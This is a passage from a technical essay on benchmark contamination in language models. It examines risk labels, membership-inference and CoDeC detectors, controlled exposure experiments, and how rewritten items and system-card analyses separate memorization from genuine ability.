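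A single label also has to apply to every model, although models differ in what they have learned. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) checked how well models could list the variables in datasets used to test causal reasoning. It flagged a model as high risk on a dataset if the model recalled more than 85 per cent of the variables and the number of names it listed was within 15 per cent of the correct number. On one dataset with seven variables, 5 of 12 models met both conditions. Llama 3.3 70B listed eight names, including all seven real ones, while Llama 3.1 8B got only one right. Llama 3.1 70B also recalled all seven but was not flagged because it listed ten names, so some of the variation in flags comes from the threshold for list length.

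Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, found a similar problem with labels based on other models' behaviour. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 three SWE-bench problems that were under suspicion because earlier reports described models reproducing their solutions or code comments. The model attempted each problem five times in separate sessions. On two of them, it wrote the same patch every time without reasoning first, and the patch matched or nearly matched the reference solution. On the third, which a report about Claude Opus 4.5 had flagged, it reasoned first and wrote varied patches. Song counts that label as a false positive. This seems too strong, because a model can train on a solution without being able to repeat it, but the label was at least a poor guide to how Opus 4.6 solved the problem.

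### Know2Guess's test of its labels

If the Know2Guess labels are accurate and models have memorized the high-risk questions, models should do better on those than on low-risk ones. Meng and colleagues compared the two groups for nine open-weight models with 0.25 to 24 billion parameters. They left out the benchmark's unanswerable questions, which are all labeled "low" for bookkeeping.

Before any matching, some models were more accurate on high-risk questions and others on low-risk ones. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B answered 50 per cent of the high-risk questions and 30 per cent of the low-risk ones correctly. FLAN-T5-XL, an older model from Google, answered 2 per cent of the high-risk questions and 45 per cent of the low-risk ones correctly.

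High- and low-risk questions might differ in more than risk, so the team matched them on domain, question type and zone. The domain is the subject area, such as medicine or trivia. The zone is a category from the benchmark's construction. Zone A has questions on more prominent subjects, zone B has questions on less prominent ones, and zone C has questions altered to make them trickier.

Matching on all three properties left only ten questions in each risk group. Two models scored 0.10 higher on the high-risk questions, three scored the same on both groups, and four scored 0.10 lower. With ten questions per group, a gap of 0.10 is a difference of one correct answer. Llama-3-8B had a gap of +0.10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to +0.30.

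Matching on fewer properties gave larger groups but very different gaps. The table shows accuracy (from 0 to 1) on high-risk questions minus accuracy on low-risk ones for four of the models.

| Model | No matching | Same domain (105 per group) | Same zone (59 per group) | Same domain, zone and type (10 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | −0.435 | −0.029 | −0.797 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.113 | +0.114 | +0.186 | +0.10 |
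| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.013 | +0.086 | −0.102 | +0.10 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | +0.199 | +0.086 | +0.424 | −0.10 |

Qwen3.5-9B did better on high-risk questions when the groups were matched on domain, but worse when they were matched on zone. Its training data and the labels were the same in both comparisons and only the selection of questions changed, so the difference in performance depends heavily on what else differs between the groups.

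Subject matter explains much of the pattern. FLAN-T5-XL scored 73 per cent on commonsense questions and below 6 per cent in every other domain. The large gap between its scores on the two groups almost disappeared once both had the same mix of domains, so the low-risk group probably has a much larger share of commonsense questions. Mistral is weak on commonsense and strong on trivia and science, which would give it a gap in the opposite direction. Qwen3.5-9B does best on commonsense, and its gap was negative when the two groups matched only in zone.

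All six newer models did better on the high-risk questions when domains were matched. This may reflect public prominence rather than contamination, because prominence is one of the clues behind the label and models can learn prominent facts from many ordinary pages. Matching on domain alone also lets the high-risk group contain more of the prominent questions in zone A. Meng and colleagues likewise attribute the shifting gaps to the make-up of the groups and say the labels cannot identify memorized items.

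Dropping the high-risk questions would produce a strange ranking, with the smallest model, FLAN-T5-Base, in first place. On the 336 questions that remain, it scored 53 per cent and Qwen3.5-9B scored 51 per cent. On all 867 questions, FLAN-T5-Base scored 30 per cent and Qwen3.5-9B scored 48 per cent.

### The label as a diagnostic test

To interpret a risk label, a reader needs to know how many contaminated items it catches, how many clean items it flags by mistake, and how common contamination is. Doctors need the same information about a disease and its test to interpret a positive result.

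Suppose a model trained on 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. The author, who does not know which ones, gives the label "high" to 80 per cent of the seen items and 30 per cent of the unseen ones.

| Label | Seen | Unseen | Total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 240 | 210 | 450 | 53% |
| Medium or low | 60 | 490 | 550 | 11% |

Nearly half of the "high" items are false alarms, and one in nine of the others was in the training data. In general, if p is the share of items the model has seen, s the share of seen items with the label "high", and f the share of unseen items with that label, then

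share of "high" items that were seen = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The result depends strongly on p, the share of items a model trained on, which varies from model to model. With s still at 0.8 and f at 0.3, if a model trained on 5 per cent of the items, 12 per cent of the "high" items were in its training data. If it trained on 80 per cent of the items, 91 per cent of the "high" items were in its training data, as were 53 per cent of the items without that label. In practice, s and f would also vary between models.

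Dropping the "high" items would help only partly. In the first example, suppose the model answers 90 per cent of seen items correctly and 50 per cent of unseen ones, for a total score of 62 per cent. Without the "high" items, its score falls to 54 per cent, which is still above the 50 per cent it gets on unseen items. The evaluator also loses 210 clean items. Even this improvement depends on the label being unrelated to difficulty, which was not the case in Know2Guess.

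None of the papers behind the three rules reports s or f. Estimating them requires knowing which items a model actually trained on.

### Checking labels against open training data

Models with fully open training data make such a check possible. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 2's training data to build sets of texts that the model was and was not trained on. These sets are meant to test automatic detectors, but they could also test annotators.

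A text counted as unseen if less than 20 per cent of its 13-grams appeared anywhere in the training data. The average overlap was 5.3 per cent. The team then selected seen texts with similar lengths and word frequencies and, where the data allowed, similar dates and quality scores. A classifier using only the words in a text could not tell the two sets apart.

Annotators could label a mixture of these texts without knowing which were seen and which were unseen. The share of seen texts labeled "high" would give s, and the share of unseen texts labeled "high" would give f.

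One part of the collection contains 1,040 GSM8K problems that OLMo 2 trained on and 1,040 that it did not. All are school arithmetic, and all are public with their answers. FormationEval's rule and *AuDiR*'s would probably give all of them the same label, so s and f would be equal and the label would not help identify which problems the model had seen. The labels might still distinguish a famous benchmark from an obscure one.

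Results from OLMo 2 might not hold for a developer with different sources and filters, and the 13-gram search can miss paraphrases.

### Agreement between annotators

Having two people label the same items independently takes less work, and it would show whether the rule is clear enough to apply consistently. The raw agreement rate can overstate their consistency, though, because some agreement happens by chance. If each annotator labels 45 per cent of items "high" at random, they will agree on whether an item is "high" about half the time (50.5 per cent). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of the items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.6.

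Annotators can agree on a risk label and still be wrong. If two annotators both judge risk by how famous a topic is, they will both label an obscure item low risk even when it has leaked. Meng and colleagues had several reviewers check their unanswerable questions, but report no agreement figure for the risk labels.

### Membership inference

When the training data are private, labels can only be compared with a model's behaviour. Membership inference uses that behaviour to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. A method gives each text a score, and texts above some threshold count as seen.

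The simplest method uses the average probability that the model assigns to each token, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen before. Stock phrases and repetitive text also get high probabilities, so other methods try to correct for this. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens. Zlib compares the model's result with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. PAC compares the text with altered versions of itself.

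Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. If the invented label above only separated "high" from "not high", its AUC would be (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75.

In a large early evaluation, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that these methods barely beat guessing in most settings. This is partly because a model sees most of its huge training collection only a few times, and partly because unseen texts often overlap with seen ones. They traced apparent successes to other differences between the seen and unseen texts, such as their dates.

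A widely used test treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen by the model and articles from after 2023 as unseen. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a word-counting program could largely separate the two groups without using the model. By picking up changes in what people write about, the program identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the newer ones.

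Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a copy of a model saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts used just before the save should resemble those used just after it, but the saved copy has trained only on the earlier ones. The researchers tested six methods on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

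Shi and colleagues had somewhat better results with OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best two of their 18 methods tied at an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, Zlib, averaged only 0.59 on pretraining text but 0.78 on midtraining text, largely because of the GSM8K problems in it. Benchmark-like items that a developer included late in training may therefore be detectable. But when they deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, and no method that worked without labelled examples was robust to this.

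A detector with an AUC of 0.68 would be less accurate than the invented label, so if the two disagreed about an item, the label would more often be right.

### The Poisoned Chalice competition

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and results of a 2026 competition that tested membership inference on whole files of source code. Entrants had full access to the models' weights and developed their methods on two sizes of StarCoder2, an open code model. The organisers then tested the methods on new files and on Mellum, a model that entrants had not been told about in advance or given data for.

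The seen files came from a collection used to train both models. The unseen files came from The Heap, a dataset of code from which the organisers had removed copies and near-copies of the training files. To prevent entrants from relying on telltale keywords, the organisers trained a word-counting classifier to separate the two groups and kept only the files it misclassified. According to the Poisoned Chalice website, every method the organisers tried did worse on these files than on a random sample.

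The two submissions were SERSEM and CalibratedProbs. SERSEM gives little weight to predictable syntax and more to traces of individual programmers, such as comments, long variable names and "TODO" notes. It also uses the model's internal activations. CalibratedProbs adjusts the average token probability for how repetitive the file is.

| Method | AUC on StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|
| SERSEM | 0.773 |
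| Min-K% | 0.597 |
| Average token probability | 0.594 |
| CalibratedProbs | 0.591 |
| PAC | 0.563 |

SERSEM also scored highest on Mellum, with 0.753, while the other methods scored between 0.568 and 0.613. CalibratedProbs had reached 0.66 in its own team's tests, but its advantage over the simple methods did not hold on the organisers' files.

SERSEM's lead may come partly from how the organisers chose the files. They kept only files that a classifier had misclassified, so reversing its answers would give the correct label every time. A method that learned from the labelled examples could have picked up part of this pattern, and the Mellum files were selected the same way. Katzy and colleagues do not report checking for this. SERSEM also needs a model's internal activations, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

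The Poisoned Chalice organisers plan to use the best method to audit and label The Heap, and they will have to choose between two kinds of error. Katzy and colleagues explain that a threshold strict enough to flag only files that were almost certainly seen would miss most seen files, while a looser one would discard many unseen files.

### CoDeC

It is easier to detect contamination across a whole dataset than in a single item. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, present a method called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. It has four steps:

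1. Measure the average log probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an item.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Record whether the model's confidence in the original item fell.
4. Repeat for every item. The score is the percentage of items for which confidence fell.

An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps the model predict the next item, because it shows the format and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the extra example can disrupt its recall. If adding an example lowered the model's confidence on 84 of 100 items, the score would be 84 per cent.

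Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80 per cent as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets scored below 20 per cent, but some reached 60 per cent, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. About 100 items are enough for a stable score. In their main test, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for Zlib.

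That result came from comparing different datasets. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC on a harder task, distinguishing the training and test portions of the same dataset. They used four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, a model trained only on the training portions. CoDeC flagged both portions every time, so it was right in 16 of 32 cases.

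The two results are compatible, because CoDeC responds to a model's familiarity with a type of text. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also rose on MMLU questions it had not seen. They consider this useful, since training on close imitations of a benchmark can also inflate benchmark scores. But a high CoDeC score therefore does not prove that the model trained on the benchmark itself, let alone on a particular item.

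Zarzecki and colleagues also tested dataset inference, which combines many weak membership scores and compares the dataset with a reference set the model has not seen. It was right in 28 of the same 32 cases. On OLMo 2, however, it wrongly flagged the training portions of MMLU and DROP, perhaps because they differ in style or difficulty from the test portions used as the reference. Across CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference, 201 of 335 checks (60 per cent) were correct. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that clear records of where training data came from are still the most reliable evidence.

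An author could run CoDeC separately on the high- and low-risk items of a benchmark such as Know2Guess, which has more than 100 of each. But a model that had trained on only the high-risk items might well get a high score on both groups, as Pythia did on both portions of the Pile. If the scores differed, the reason could again be that one group has more commonsense questions. A model whose training ended before the benchmark and its sources appeared would be a useful comparison, because contamination could not explain a gap between that model's scores on the two groups.

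Anyone who adds a detector's result to a risk label should also record how they got that result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends listing what the detector looked for, what access to the model it needed, what data was used to set its threshold, how often it raises false alarms, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

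## Whether item records can separate memorization from knowledge

Even a perfectly reliable record of exposure would not show whether a model answered correctly only because it had seen the item. Angulo and colleagues compare this problem to two students who both score 92 per cent in an exam, one of whom reasoned through every question while the other had the answer key.

With language models there are more than two possibilities. A model can arrive at a correct answer in at least four ways:

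- Verbatim recall: the model reproduces the wording of an item or its solution.
- Recall of an answer: the model has linked this question to its answer, but can do little else with the link.
- Knowledge of a fact: the model has learned something that it can also use in other questions.
- Reasoning to an answer: the model works the answer out from the question and from general knowledge.

Suppose an item asks for the capital of Burkina Faso. Nobody can deduce that it is Ouagadougou, so a model can only know it from exposure, and exposure is no reason to discount a correct answer. However, the model may have learned only a reply to that particular sentence. An evaluator could check by asking which city to visit to see Burkina Faso's parliament.

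A competition problem is the opposite case, because it is meant to test whether a contestant can find the solution, and a model that has already seen the solution can skip that step. Claude Opus 4.5 probably recalled its answer of 237 to the AIME question in this way. An exposure field could have the same entry for both questions, but the exposure would only be a problem for the AIME question.

Experiments suggest that the form of exposure affects what a model learns. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same text, but gave one model in each pair extra passages, biographies and test items. They then trained further models on paraphrases of the biographies. At high repetition, the larger of these was better at giving personal details from a name alone than a model trained on exact copies. The varied wording had apparently produced something closer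 to knowledge. However, a model trained on paraphrased test questions from MMLU failed to answer the originals.

### The argument for using records

The case for using item records to measure memorization has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The record correctly identifies the items that the model trained on.
2. Training on an item raises the model's score on it.
3. The exposed and unexposed items are otherwise alike.
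4. Therefore, the gap between the model's scores on the two groups measures memorization.

All three premises can be true in an experiment where the researchers control the training data. For a commercial model, an outsider usually has to take at least two of them on trust.

### Errors in the record

Premise 1 can fail even when the developer supplies the information. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first stated that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. It later corrected this to say that it had trained on a reshuffled split drawn from both the public training set and the public test set. The reported scores were still usable because they came from a semi-private set outside the training data. But anyone relying on the first version to sort the public puzzles would have counted exposed test items as unexposed.

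Checking the record against the model's own output can also mislead. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports ten experiments run during the training of a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one, which replicated an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues, the model completed 74.4 per cent of a set of sequences word for word, although none had appeared in its training data in exactly that form. Verbatim recall is therefore good evidence that a model trained on closely related text, but weaker evidence that it trained on a particular copy.

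A defender of records can reply that mistakes tend to hide a gap rather than create one. If the effect of exposure is the same for every item and errors in the record have nothing to do with difficulty, then

observed gap = true gap × (share seen in the "exposed" group − share seen in the other group).

With the invented risk label above, 53 per cent of items under one label and 11 per cent under the other had been seen, so a true gap of 40 points between seen and unseen items would appear as a gap of only about 17 points between the two labels. This reply is sound, but an outsider doesn't know the two shares and so cannot work back from 17 to 40.

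### How much exposure raises a score

Researchers test premise 2 by adding test items to training data in known amounts. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

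| Parameters | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by nearly 16. The gain also depends on how much other data the model trains on. The 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points from 12 copies when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no detectable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. Most recent models train on far more than the Chinchilla amount. Llama 3 70B, for example, trained on over ten times as much.

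Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated the experiment with seven times the Chinchilla amount of training data. Their model was about the size of the largest one in the table, but four copies raised its score by only about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned each test item to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. Larger models memorized items from fewer copies, and for a given number of copies, models trained on more text memorized less. Among the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

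Exposure can even lower a score. Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande either as fill-in-the-blank sentences or as multiple-choice questions. When tested in the other format, the models were less accurate on these items than on items they had never seen. The same may have happened with Olmo 3 and GSM8K.

Contamination affects problems that require a written solution differently from multiple-choice questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, into the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question,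 but it has to reproduce a whole solution to answer a MATH problem from memory.

An exposure field that reads "four copies" could correspond to a score gain of 20 points, one point or zero. The record would also need to include the model's size and the amount of training data for anyone to predict the gain even roughly.

### Forgetting, and what brings items back

The timing of exposure also matters, because models forget. Bordt and colleagues inserted test items early in the training of their smallest model, then continued training on new text. After another five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, they could no longer detect any advantage on those items, even the ones repeated 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens.

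They also added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared. A gain of about two points remained on two of the benchmarks, and scores on the other two no longer differed significantly from the clean model's.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ, so the direct weight of an earlier update falls to (1 − γλ)ᵀ after T further steps. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5 per cent remains after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the small model was faster than this calculation implies. On this basis, Bordt and colleagues estimate that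 OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40 per cent of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 per cent. These estimates are rough, because early data also influences everything the model learns later.

In the Hubble experiments, models showed no measurable memorization by the end of training of test items that appeared only in the first quarter. They memorized items that appeared only in the last quarter more than items spread throughout training. Bordt and colleagues instead found the largest effect when an item's copies were evenly spaced. Both teams found that early exposure had the least effect.

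However, contamination that is not visible in a model's scores after pretraining may become visible after post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they inserted five copies of the GSM8K arithmetic problems and of MBPP, a set of Python exercises, into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated versions had little or no consistent advantage over the clean ones. They then gave both versions the same post-training, which contained no test items. The advantage reappeared in almost every case, at 2 to 4 percentage points.

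The models had evidently kept something that the earlier test did not detect, so forgetting during pretraining is a poor reason to leave early exposure out of a record, particularly for items that resemble post-training tasks.

### When exposed items are easier or harder

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend with ordinary data because items spread across the web for reasons that may be related to their difficulty. Similar differences between groups made the date splits and the Know2Guess gaps hard to interpret.

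One solution is to test each item on two versions of the same model, one that has seen the item's answer and one that has not. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) does this with 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values for a missing part. Only one value makes the program work, and nothing in the task indicates which. Singh fine-tuned one version of each model on the answers to half the tasks and the other version on the answers to the remaining half.

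| Model and language | Without the answer in training | With the answer in training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

Without the answer, the models could only guess, so they scored close to 25 per cent. The gains must have come from recalling answers, because there was nothing to reason from. This is convincing evidence that exposure alone can raise a score. The size of the gains is less informative about real benchmarks, because Singh repeated each training record 32 times but also scaled down the fine-tuning's influence on the model, and a developer's training run would involve neither.

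Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the Hubble models to measure what happens when exposure is related to difficulty. They drew test sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30 per cent of them exposed, and tried to recover the score of the clean model from the contaminated model's answers. One method reduces the weight of items that the model has probably seen. A second, combined method also estimates what the model would have done without exposure. It gives each item the score

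P(seen) × P(right without exposure) + P(not seen) × actual result,

where the actual result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, there is a 90 per cent chance that it had seen the question, and it would otherwise have had a 30 per cent chance of getting it right. The question then counts for 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 instead of 1.

The table shows the typical error in percentage points when the exposed questions had 64 or 256 copies in the training data.

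| Method | Exposed questions chosen at random | Exposed questions easy | Exposed questions hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Less weight on questions probably seen | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Combined method | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

If the exposed questions were easy, the clean model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so removing them made the score less accurate. If they were hard, removing them left an easier test, so the corrected score was still far too high. An evaluator who drops every item labeled "high" risk could make either mistake without knowing it.

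Wei and colleagues propose that developers make premise 3 true by design. A developer would "spike" its training data with a few randomly chosen test items at known rates, then use those items to calibrate a membership inference method. Ten examples were enough to calibrate the simplest method, and passages from Wikipedia worked about as well as items from the benchmark itself. The method could hardly detect questions that appeared only once in the training data, but leaving these uncorrected inflated scores by only 1.8 points. The experiments covered only exact copies, and outsiders could not use spiking without the developer's help.

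### What the gap measures

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the gap measures the effect of exposure, which can include more than memorization. For example, on a quiz about capital cities, a gap between facts that were in the training data and facts that were not would mostly reflect knowledge.

Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested their contaminated and clean models on GSMPlus (arithmetic) and HumanEval (programming), two related benchmarks that they had not inserted into the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, the contaminated models' extra advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did better on the related ones, though by less. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning had turned part of the leaked material into a more general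 ability. The HumanEval result supports this conclusion better than the GSMPlus result, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems and is not really separate from the leak.

A score gap between exposed and unexposed items is also weak evidence about any individual item. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on exposed items and 62 per cent on unexposed ones, the groups are equally difficult, and exposure never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Then 62 of every 80 correct answers on exposed items, or about 78 per cent, would have been correct without exposure. The other 18 were correct only because of exposure, but the item records cannot show which ones they are.

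### Comparing two models

Evaluators who cannot control the training data sometimes compare two models. They reason that if exposed items are inherently easier, they should be easier for both models. Subtracting one model's score gap between exposed and unexposed items from the other's should then remove the effect of difficulty.

| | Exposed items | Unexposed items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
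| Newer model | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| Gain | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The newer model gained 8 points more on exposed items than on unexposed ones, but this difference can arise without memorization. Suppose neither model has memorized anything, and the benchmark has textbook questions and multi-step problems. Three quarters of the exposed items are textbook questions, compared with one quarter of the unexposed items. The older model gets 65 per cent of textbook questions and 45 per cent of multi-step problems right, and the newer model gets 89 and 53 per cent. The newer model's score on exposed items is then 0.75 × 89 + 0.25 × 53 = 80, and its score on unexposed items is 0.25 × 89 + 0.75 × 53 = 62. The older model's scores are 60 and 50. These scores match the ones in the table.

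Subtraction removes the effect of a difference in difficulty only if that difference changes both models' scores by the same number of points. Here the newer model had improved mainly on textbook questions, which were more common in the exposed group. Comparing the groups within each type of question would reveal this, provided the evaluator had recorded the type.

The 8-point difference could also be due to chance. With 200 items in each group, its standard error is about 6.7 points if the answers are independent, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 21. Testing both models on the same items, as here, usually narrows the interval somewhat. A developer may also have trained the newer model on many similar problems, which can raise scores even on items that nobody copied.

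Even if memorization is the cause, the newer model may not have seen more test items. A larger model can memorize more from the same copies, and a different post-training method can bring back items that seemed forgotten. The 8 points could also underestimate the effect of memorization, because the comparison measures only the increase since the older model. If both gaps were due entirely to memorization, it would account for 18 points of the newer model's score.

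### Changing the items

Evaluators can get better evidence by changing an item so that a memorized answer no longer helps. In an early example, GSM1k (2024), researchers wrote new arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded some MATH problems without changing the numbers, and in others kept the wording but changed the numbers and the answer. Models that had trained on as many as 316 copies of the originals scored between 0 and 0.02 per cent on the changed versions. The models had learned particular strings of text and failed even when only the wording changed. These were very small models that could not otherwise do competition mathematics, so a more capable model might still learn something general from the same copies.

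When a model has memorized the link between a question and its answer, changing the correct answer is a better test than rewording the question. Singh reworded the programming tasks and changed their table or function structure, but the gains from exposure remained in all eight comparisons, at 2.8 to 10.3 points. Each task came with a unique key that Singh had paired with the right value during training, and the model could still use this key after the rewording. A person's name or an unusual number could serve as the same kind of cue in an ordinary benchmark question.

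Randomness in the output can also disrupt verbatim recall, because a single wrong token can interrupt a memorized solution. This is more likely in long solutions. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, lightly contaminated models lost about half their score, while the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

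In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used changed items from benchmarks including CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had found most of the CharXiv question-and-answer pairs in its pretraining data, despite its filters. It then rewrote 100 items by hand so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

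Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination probably contributed little to Claude Mythos Preview's score. With only 100 items, the comparison could have missed a few points gained from memorization, and the rewritten items may have been slightly easier. The comparison is still much better evidence than the search of the training data, which alone would have made the score look worthless.

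The method doesn't work for every question, because some have no suitable variant. Anthropic found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, in its training data. Only a few of the questions involved charts or figures that Anthropic could easily alter, and testing on those alone would have given a biased result. Anthropic left the MMMU-Pro score out of the system card. The question about Burkina Faso has the same limitation, because an evaluator can reword it but cannot change the capital.

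### Reading the model's output

Anthropic looked for memorization in solutions to three versions of SWE-bench, whose software problems come from public code repositories. A Claude model compared each proposed fix with the reference fix and gave a probability that the solution was memorized. It looked for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other approaches were possible, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program looked for long copied comments.

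Anthropic marked a problem if any attempt by any of the models looked memorized. Claude Mythos Preview's score after removing marked problems could therefore leave out some that only an older model had memorized. Since any cutoff would be arbitrary, Anthropic recalculated the scores across the full range of thresholds. A strict threshold keeps only problems with little sign of memorization, and a threshold of 1 keeps every problem.

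| Benchmark, all problems | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

Claude Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems remained. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8 to 15 per cent of each benchmark, its lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Even if it had shrunk by 3.5 points on all three benchmarks, the leads would still be 9.6, 20.9 and 6.0 points.

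As Anthropic added the marked problems back, the older models' success rates fell, so these problems were evidently harder for them. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate stayed roughly level. Anthropic considers this consistent with Claude Mythos Preview having memorized some of the marked problems, but the model could also just be better at hard problems. The two-model comparison has the same ambiguity.

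The sweep makes it unlikely that copied solutions explain most of the lead. It is weaker evidence against memorization that leaves no trace in the code. A model might remember which file contains a bug, or the idea behind the fix, and write the fix in its own way. Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect and points to similar gains on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. Those gains do not depend on the detectors, but outsiders cannot check them.

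A single label such as "memorized" can be too simple when an attempt involves both reasoning and recall. In one attempt, Claude Mythos Preview worked out a solution, built it and tested it. At the end, it appeared to recall the reference fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly. The exact match did not mean that the model needed the reference fix to solve the problem.

Anthropic reported less detail for Claude Opus 4.7. In the blog post *incomparable swe bench pro scores*, ddxgz quotes a footnote to the announcement saying that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when the problems flagged for memorization are excluded. ddxgz objects that Anthropic published a SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3 per cent without naming those problems or giving the score with them removed. The objection is fair, because a flag on each item would let others repeat the calculation for their own models.

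Comparisons between exposed and unexposed problems are becoming less informative on SWE-bench Verified, the older version of the benchmark. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5 per cent in a table of June 2026 results. When a model solves nearly every problem, its scores on the two groups will be close whether or not it has memorized any.

The length of a model's response can help separate recall from deduction. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and Anthropic believed that some of the answers had leaked into its training data. It gave Claude Mythos Preview the questions without search tools and with its separate reasoning mode off, and the model still got 24.0 per cent right. Some responses ran to more than 5,000 tokens and systematically narrowed down the options using facts the model already knew. Among responses of 5,000 tokens or fewer, 15.1 per cent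 of the answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization. The model may still have known some of these correct answers from ordinary web pages or worked them out quickly.

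## Paraphrased and translated test items

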